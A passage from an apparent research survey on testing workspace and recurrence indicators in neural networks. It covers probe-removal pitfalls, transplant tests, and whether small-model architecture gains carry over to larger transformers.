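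Of the 81 components that Ahmad and colleagues could test in this way, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The fitted lines also predicted the effects of intermediate strengths left out of the fit. But the researchers had selected the components for their connection to words about truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten attention heads they could test on the name task fitted the rule.

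Under either explanation, a small loss in performance after ablating a workspace doesn't show that the network made little use of it. A weak response to a transplant is also inconclusive, because later components can offset the change. A strong response is better evidence that the network uses the workspace, because compensation would rarely produce the specific hybrid answer by accident.

### Removing one direction

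Experimenters often remove a single direction from a network's state, as Wang and Reid did with concepts in the J-space. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that this may leave the information in place. Suppose a network stores the same number $y$ twice, in the state $(y, y)$, and a simple classifier learns to read the first copy. Removing the direction that the classifier uses leaves $(0, y)$. If later layers read the first copy, the network fails even though its state still contains $y$. If they read the second, the network succeeds, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that it never needed $y$.

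Jiang tested this by training a new classifier after each removal. In a transformer that tracked how deeply brackets were nested, the original and new classifiers were both 100% accurate, although the removal had reduced the network's own accuracy above chance by almost a third. In Mamba, a different type of sequence model, classifiers for whether a string contained an odd or even number of ones were 98.7% accurate before the removal and 98.8% accurate after it.

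Jiang then removed directions one at a time until new classifiers did no better than chance or the total reached 100. On the odd-or-even task and one that required tracking a series of rearrangements, removing a single direction had eliminated at most 4.9% of the networks' accuracy above chance. Removing the whole set eliminated between 78% and 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and network, while removing equally many random directions eliminated at most 3.9%. It would therefore have been wrong to conclude from the single-direction test that the networks did not need the information.

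Qwen3.6-27B may therefore have kept a concept in another form when it answered most of Wang and Reid's questions despite losing the concept's direction. Training a new classifier on the edited states would take little compute and could check this. Jiang's method covers only information that a linear classifier can read, and in larger pretrained models it usually ran out of directions to remove before the classifiers fell to chance accuracy.

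### How far the transplant test reaches

The main models performed well in somewhat larger worlds, giving 95% hybrid answers without retraining when there were eight objects, eight people and eight places. Those worlds still consist of sixteen sentences in a fixed format, and every question takes at most two steps.

He and Wu also ran the test on one pretrained language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The model first named the owner of something, then received a list of locker codes and had to give that owner's code. Transplanting the internal representation of the name raised the number of hybrid answers from 12 to 71 out of 128. The pattern of attention from the answer to the list was the counterpart of the receiver's queries. Restoring and installing that pattern had the predicted effects in 70 of the 72 cases that the transplant had changed, compared with 2 for random patterns.

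The message in this experiment was a word in the conversation, and He and Wu set up the task so that they knew where the word was and what would read it. In the J-space, researchers would first have to find out which parts of the model read a given concept and what other information those parts have. He and Wu suggest representations like these as the next target but have not tested them.

A network can also pass the transplant test without a workspace. He and Wu trained two models whose modules send messages directly to one another, with no common store. The models gave 410 and 399 hybrid answers out of 512, compared with 23 and 18 without a transplant. A version with slots like those of Goyal and colleagues also passed. The transplant and query tests detect whether a receiver uses what another module sends. Only the test with three receivers addresses whether the same content is available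 to several modules, and He and Wu ran it on two models they had built to share one source.

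## Which small-scale results carry over to larger models, 2021 to 2026

He and Wu's language model has 6.9 million parameters, and many of the other networks trained with and without an indicator are smaller. Qwen3.6-27B is about 4,000 times larger than He and Wu's model. An advantage at one size may not exist at the other. Researchers have rarely checked this for workspaces or self-models, but they have checked it for dozens of other changes to the transformer.

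### Changes that did not transfer

By 2021, researchers had proposed many improvements to the transformer, yet the most widely used models had adopted few of them. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, rebuilt more than 40 variants in one codebase and compared them with a standard transformer of 223 million parameters. They kept the training settings fixed and matched either parameter count or computation as closely as they could.

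Most changes brought no meaningful improvement. Most of those that helped were small, such as a different activation function, made the network larger or slower, or came from the codebase Narang and colleagues used. This last group suggests that an improvement can depend on unreported details of the surrounding code. Errors in reimplementing the changes are a less likely explanation for the failures, because Narang and colleagues asked the creators of 12 techniques to check the new versions, and all six who replied found them correct.

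One of the variants, the Universal Transformer, is recurrent because it applies the same block repeatedly. Early in training, its loss (prediction error, so lower is better) was 2.40, compared with 2.18 for the standard transformer. Narang and colleagues tried 25 other configurations and reduced the loss to 2.265. The changes that worked were making the model slightly larger and cutting the number of repetitions from 16 to 2, which removed most of the recurrence. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the original Universal Transformer had only 84 million parameters, but it also did about four times as much computation as the standard transformer.

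Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) then varied the size in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, training more than 100 models with between 15 million and 40 billion parameters. The table gives the loss for five of the designs. The standard transformer has 16 million parameters at the smallest size and 2.9 billion at the largest. An automated search produced the Evolved Transformer. Mixture of softmaxes combines several sets of word probabilities, and gated linear units let one part of a layer scale another.

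| Size | Standard | Evolved | Universal | Mixture of softmaxes | Gated linear units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 2.47 | 2.45 | 2.73 | 2.37 | 2.35 |
| Small | 2.02 | 2.04 | 2.12 | 1.98 | 1.97 |
| Base | 1.75 | 1.79 | 1.91 | 1.70 | 1.71 |
| Large | 1.61 | 1.62 | 1.67 | 1.56 | 1.56 |
| XL | 1.49 | 1.55 | Not trained | 1.45 | 1.49 |

The Evolved Transformer's lead was gone by the second size. Gated linear units kept theirs through four sizes and lost it at the fifth.

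The Universal Transformer does worse than the standard Transformer at every size label, but models with the same label can differ greatly in their number of parameters. The Large Universal Transformer has 283 million parameters, while the standard Large model has 738 million. Its loss was 1.67. Interpolating between the standard models gives a loss of about 1.72 for the same number of parameters and 1.64 for the same amount of computation. The Large Universal Transformer therefore needed fewer parameters than a standard model would for the same loss, but no less computation, as was also true of the recurrent image network of 2020. At 127 million parameters, the Universal Transformer's loss was 1.91, against an interpolated 1.87, so a study that stopped at that size would have missed the saving in parameters. The Large version also had a much wider inner layer than the smaller ones. Tay and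 colleagues had first tried adding repetitions, which increased computation without improving performance.

Models with a lower loss did not always perform better on other tasks. As ALBERT, another design that reuses one layer's weights throughout, grew, its loss fell from 2.36 to 2.20, but its average score on a set of language-understanding tasks also fell, from 73.7 to 62.9. Tay and colleagues suspect this is partly because their version also shared weights between the two halves of the network.

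### When two curves cross

Loss often falls roughly as a power of the number of parameters $N$. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a network with a workspace and a baseline follow

$$L_{\text{workspace}} = 8N^{-0.10}, \qquad L_{\text{baseline}} = 12N^{-0.13}$$

The baseline starts out worse but improves faster. The curves cross where $N^{0.03} = 12/8$, which gives $N = 1.5^{1/0.03}$, or about 740,000 parameters.

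| Parameters | Workspace | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.19 | 3.62 |
| 100,000 | 2.53 | 2.69 |
| 1 million | 2.01 | 1.99 |
| 1 billion | 1.01 | 0.81 |

The workspace network outperforms the baseline at 100,000 parameters but does worse at a billion, and both results are correct. Experimenters who could train only the two smallest sizes would still see a sign that the workspace's advantage might not last, because it shrinks from 12% to 6% between them.

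The small models were not enough to show where the curves cross, however. If the baseline's exponent were 0.12 instead of 0.13, the crossing would move from 740,000 parameters to about 640 million, and differences between random seeds could easily shift a measured exponent by 0.01. Several small models can therefore show that an advantage is shrinking, but testing whether it survives at a billion parameters requires a model of about that size.

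### A stricter test in 2026

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the 2021 exercise with newer modifications and larger models. They trained a baseline and 19 modified transformers, each with 1.2 billion parameters, on the same 23 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) with the same settings, and averaged each model's accuracy over 12 tasks. Across three baseline runs with different random seeds, this average had a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. They conclude that a claimed gain of less than about half a percentage point could be due to chance.

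Six changes passed an ordinary significance test. But with 19 tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 62%, and only two changes remained significant after a correction for this. One of them rearranged the steps that rescale the network's activity. At 3 billion parameters, training with this change broke down at nearly the same point for all three seeds. A real gain at small scale can therefore be useless in a larger model because the larger model cannot be trained with the change, at least not with the same settings.

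Seven other promising changes did complete training at 3 billion parameters, and all seven still beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. Their ranking changed a lot. The best at 1.2 billion came sixth of the seven, and one that had been indistinguishable from the baseline came first. Zhao and colleagues infer that the direction of an effect carries over better than the ranking. That is plausible, but the seven results are not independent, because each compares a single run with the same single baseline run. If that baseline run did unusually badly, all seven changes look better than they are. It would have to have done very badly to account for even the smallest gain, though, which is more than four times the standard deviation measured at the smaller size.

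Accuracy was also much more sensitive than loss to some changes in attention. One replacement for the usual attention weights raised the loss by 2.4% but lowered average accuracy by 16 points. Experimenters who compare a workspace with a control only on next-word prediction could miss a difference this large, whether it favors the workspace or the control.

None of these 19 changes is a proposed indicator of consciousness. Most are small adjustments, and there is no obvious reason to expect a bigger change, such as adding a workspace, to carry over to larger models more easily.

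### Recurrence with and without a hierarchy

The 2025 Hierarchical Reasoning Model is closer to the indicators. It has 27 million parameters and two recurrent modules that update at different speeds, and it attracted attention for doing well for its size on the visual puzzles of the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested the model's parts in August 2025. When it replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of similar size, the transformer came within about five percentage points of the original's score without any tuning. The hierarchical version also used more computation, which may account for some of that gap.

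An outer loop that repeatedly runs the model on its own previous result mattered much more than the hierarchy, and the transformer version had this loop too. The finding therefore counts against the hierarchy but not against recurrence. It covers only one model size and one family of puzzles. Its lesson for scaling is indirect: building a larger version for the sake of the hierarchy would have meant enlarging the less important part.

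### CART and its controls

In *CART*, Capps (2026) trained a recurrent language model and many variants of it on a single consumer graphics card. CART passes text through six ordinary layers, then through one block repeated 6, 8 or 10 times, and then through a final layer. The repeated block uses keys and values that the network computes only once, after the sixth layer. Capps trained the model at four widths, from 256 to 1,024 numbers per token, with three seeds each and about a billion tokens of text.

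At width 1,024, Capps also trained two dense models, in which every layer has its own weights. The 7-layer model stores as many parameters as CART. The 12-layer model has roughly as many as CART would have if each repetition counted separately, and judging by the paper's cost figures, it does about as much computation as CART. The paper gives CART's stored size as 75 million parameters in some places and 125 million in others, but both dense models look well matched to CART if one uses the larger count throughout.

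The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, and lower is better.

| Network at width 1,024 | Perplexity | Seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, 12 layers | 18.32 | 3 |
| Dense, 7 layers | 20.13 | 3 |
| CART, 6 repetitions | 20.35 | 3 |
| CART, 1 repetition | 20.57 | 1 |
| CART, keys and values recomputed at each repetition | 20.14 | 1 |
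| CART, separate weights for each repetition | 19.22 | 1 |
| CART, separate weights and ordinary self-attention | 19.27 | 1 |
| CART, no signal giving the number of the repetition | 20.35 | 1 |
| CART, no gate on the state it carries over | 20.44 | 1 |
| CART, no blending of earlier states | 20.49 | 1 |

CART performed 1% to 2% worse than the 7-layer control, despite doing about two-thirds more computation, and about 10% worse than the 12-layer control. The recurrent image network of 2020, by contrast, beat its control with the same number of parameters.

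The single-seed variants suggest some reasons. Five extra repetitions improved perplexity by 0.22 over the average CART run, but by only 0.12 over the CART run with the same seed. Perplexity varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.08, so the repetitions may have contributed very little. Giving each repetition its own weights improved perplexity by 1.13, which is much larger than the variation between seeds. The model also did as well without the signal that distinguishes one repetition from another, so the block was probably doing much the same thing each time.

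Even with separate weights, CART stayed about 5% behind the 12-layer model. Capps attributes this remaining gap to the overall layout, because removing the other components one at a time made no clear difference. But at least one other difference remained in the variants, since CART's layers compress their keys and values to a quarter of the usual width, while the dense models use ordinary attention. Testing a dense model with the same compression would show how much of the gap could be due to the layout.

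In Capps's experiments, short training runs gave misleading results, as small networks can. In a preliminary round of 3,000 steps, 8 repetitions did best at the three larger widths and 6 at the smallest. After 30,500 steps, both results had reversed. At width 1,024, going from 2 repetitions to 6 improved perplexity by about 4% in the preliminary round, but going from 1 to 6 improved it by about 1% after full training. The gate on the carried-over state also seemed to help at first, by 1.2% at step 5,000, but made no difference by the end.

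Running the trained model for more repetitions did not help either. It correctly supplied the last word of 23.0% of test passages with the 6 repetitions used in training, but only 18.6% with 16. Huginn does improve with more repetitions, but its developers varied the number during training.

There are no dense models at the smaller widths, so it is unclear whether the 10% gap between CART and the dense model grows or shrinks with size. At width 1,024, CART was trained on only about a quarter of the text that a common rule of thumb recommends for its effective size. The text was ordinary prose without code or mathematics, and a recurrent network might gain more from material that has to be worked through in steps.

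### Why an advantage disappears

Researchers who move to a larger model usually change the task as well, so a result may fail to transfer because of the new task rather than the model's size. Many indicator experiments use tasks that need the structure being tested. In He and Wu's main models, for instance, the modules had to pool their separate memories. A language model receives all the relevant text in one input, so a workspace might fail to help it because the task no longer requires one. Training the larger network on the original task would show whether size or the task caused the failure.

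In other cases, a better baseline shows that most of the advantage did not come from the structure. *Going Deeper With Memories* (Khadangi, 2026) describes a language model that reads text as 2,048 individual bytes and compresses them in stages to a bottleneck of 16 positions, where it refines the result twice with the same weights. With about 100 million parameters, it reached 1.0134 bits per byte (lower is better), compared with 1.0457 for a transformer of the same size. Khadangi also trained a network that uses the same kind of memory block but no compression, and it reached 1.0187. More than four-fifths of the improvement therefore did not require the bottleneck. All the models were the same size, so the small remaining difference could grow or vanish in larger ones.

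A larger baseline may also learn to do what the added structure does. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) provides evidence of this in vision. It compared how well different image networks match activity in the primate visual system. Built-in assumptions such as convolution and recurrence helped when training data were limited, but differences between architectures shrank as the data grew. The workspace-like structure in Claude suggests that the same could happen with workspaces, which would leave an experiment without a true control.

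A network can also have the structure without using it. He and Wu's single-reader models, for example, had a broadcast but didn't use it. In Khadangi's model, separate connections carry the original bytes and the intermediate states around the 16-position bottleneck, so the model's score alone doesn't show how much information passes through the bottleneck. Larger networks probably have more ways around a bottleneck because they have more room to keep information elsewhere.

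Transplants could help distinguish these last two explanations. They should have little effect in a workspace that the larger network bypasses, but they should change a baseline's answers if it has learned its own workspace. Both explanations may hold for the same pair of networks.

The last obstacle is that some structures slow training or require more computation. In Narang and colleagues' tests, the Universal Transformer completed 0.88 training steps per second and the standard transformer 3.50. At the largest size Tay and colleagues tried, mixture of softmaxes used 76% more computation than the standard model and reached a loss of 1.45 instead of 1.49. A structure can improve a model at every size and still be a worse use of computation than a larger standard model. Small experiments seldom reveal this, because a slower network is only a minor inconvenience at that scale.

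### Advantages that persisted

Mixture of softmaxes had lower loss than the standard model at all five sizes, and it used nearly the same amount of computation up to 800 million parameters. This result and the seven changes that still helped at 3 billion parameters show that small-scale improvements often fail to carry over to larger models, but not always.

Networks with many expert modules are a more relevant success. In a Switch Transformer, a small router sends each token to one of several expert layers, so the model can have many more parameters without doing much more computation. In Narang and colleagues' tests, a Switch Transformer using about as much computation as the standard transformer reached a loss of 1.758, compared with 1.838 for the standard model. Tay and colleagues' Large Switch Transformer reached 1.56 with a third less computation than the standard Large model, which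 reached 1.61. Their XL version did worse than the Large one, but they say their way of enlarging it was far from ideal and advise against concluding much from the result.

This design has separate modules and selects among them, but it lacks a common store and a broadcast. Its advantage may come entirely from the extra parameters, since modules that share a network often fail to specialise. It therefore gives some evidence that modularity is practical in large models, but none about workspaces.

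Recurrence still seems to save parameters in larger models. The saving appears in the 2020 image network, in Tay and colleagues' largest Universal Transformer and, without matched controls, in Ouro. CART is the exception. An advantage at equal computation has been much harder to find.

For workspaces and self-models, there is little evidence beyond small networks. Dossa and colleagues' navigation agent comes closest to a test of size. Its lead disappeared as the memory grew, as in the invented example, but the learning rates also differed, so the cause is uncertain. Training both agents at several overall sizes, with equally careful tuning and enough seeds to measure the gap at each size, would show whether the lead shrinks as the networks grow.
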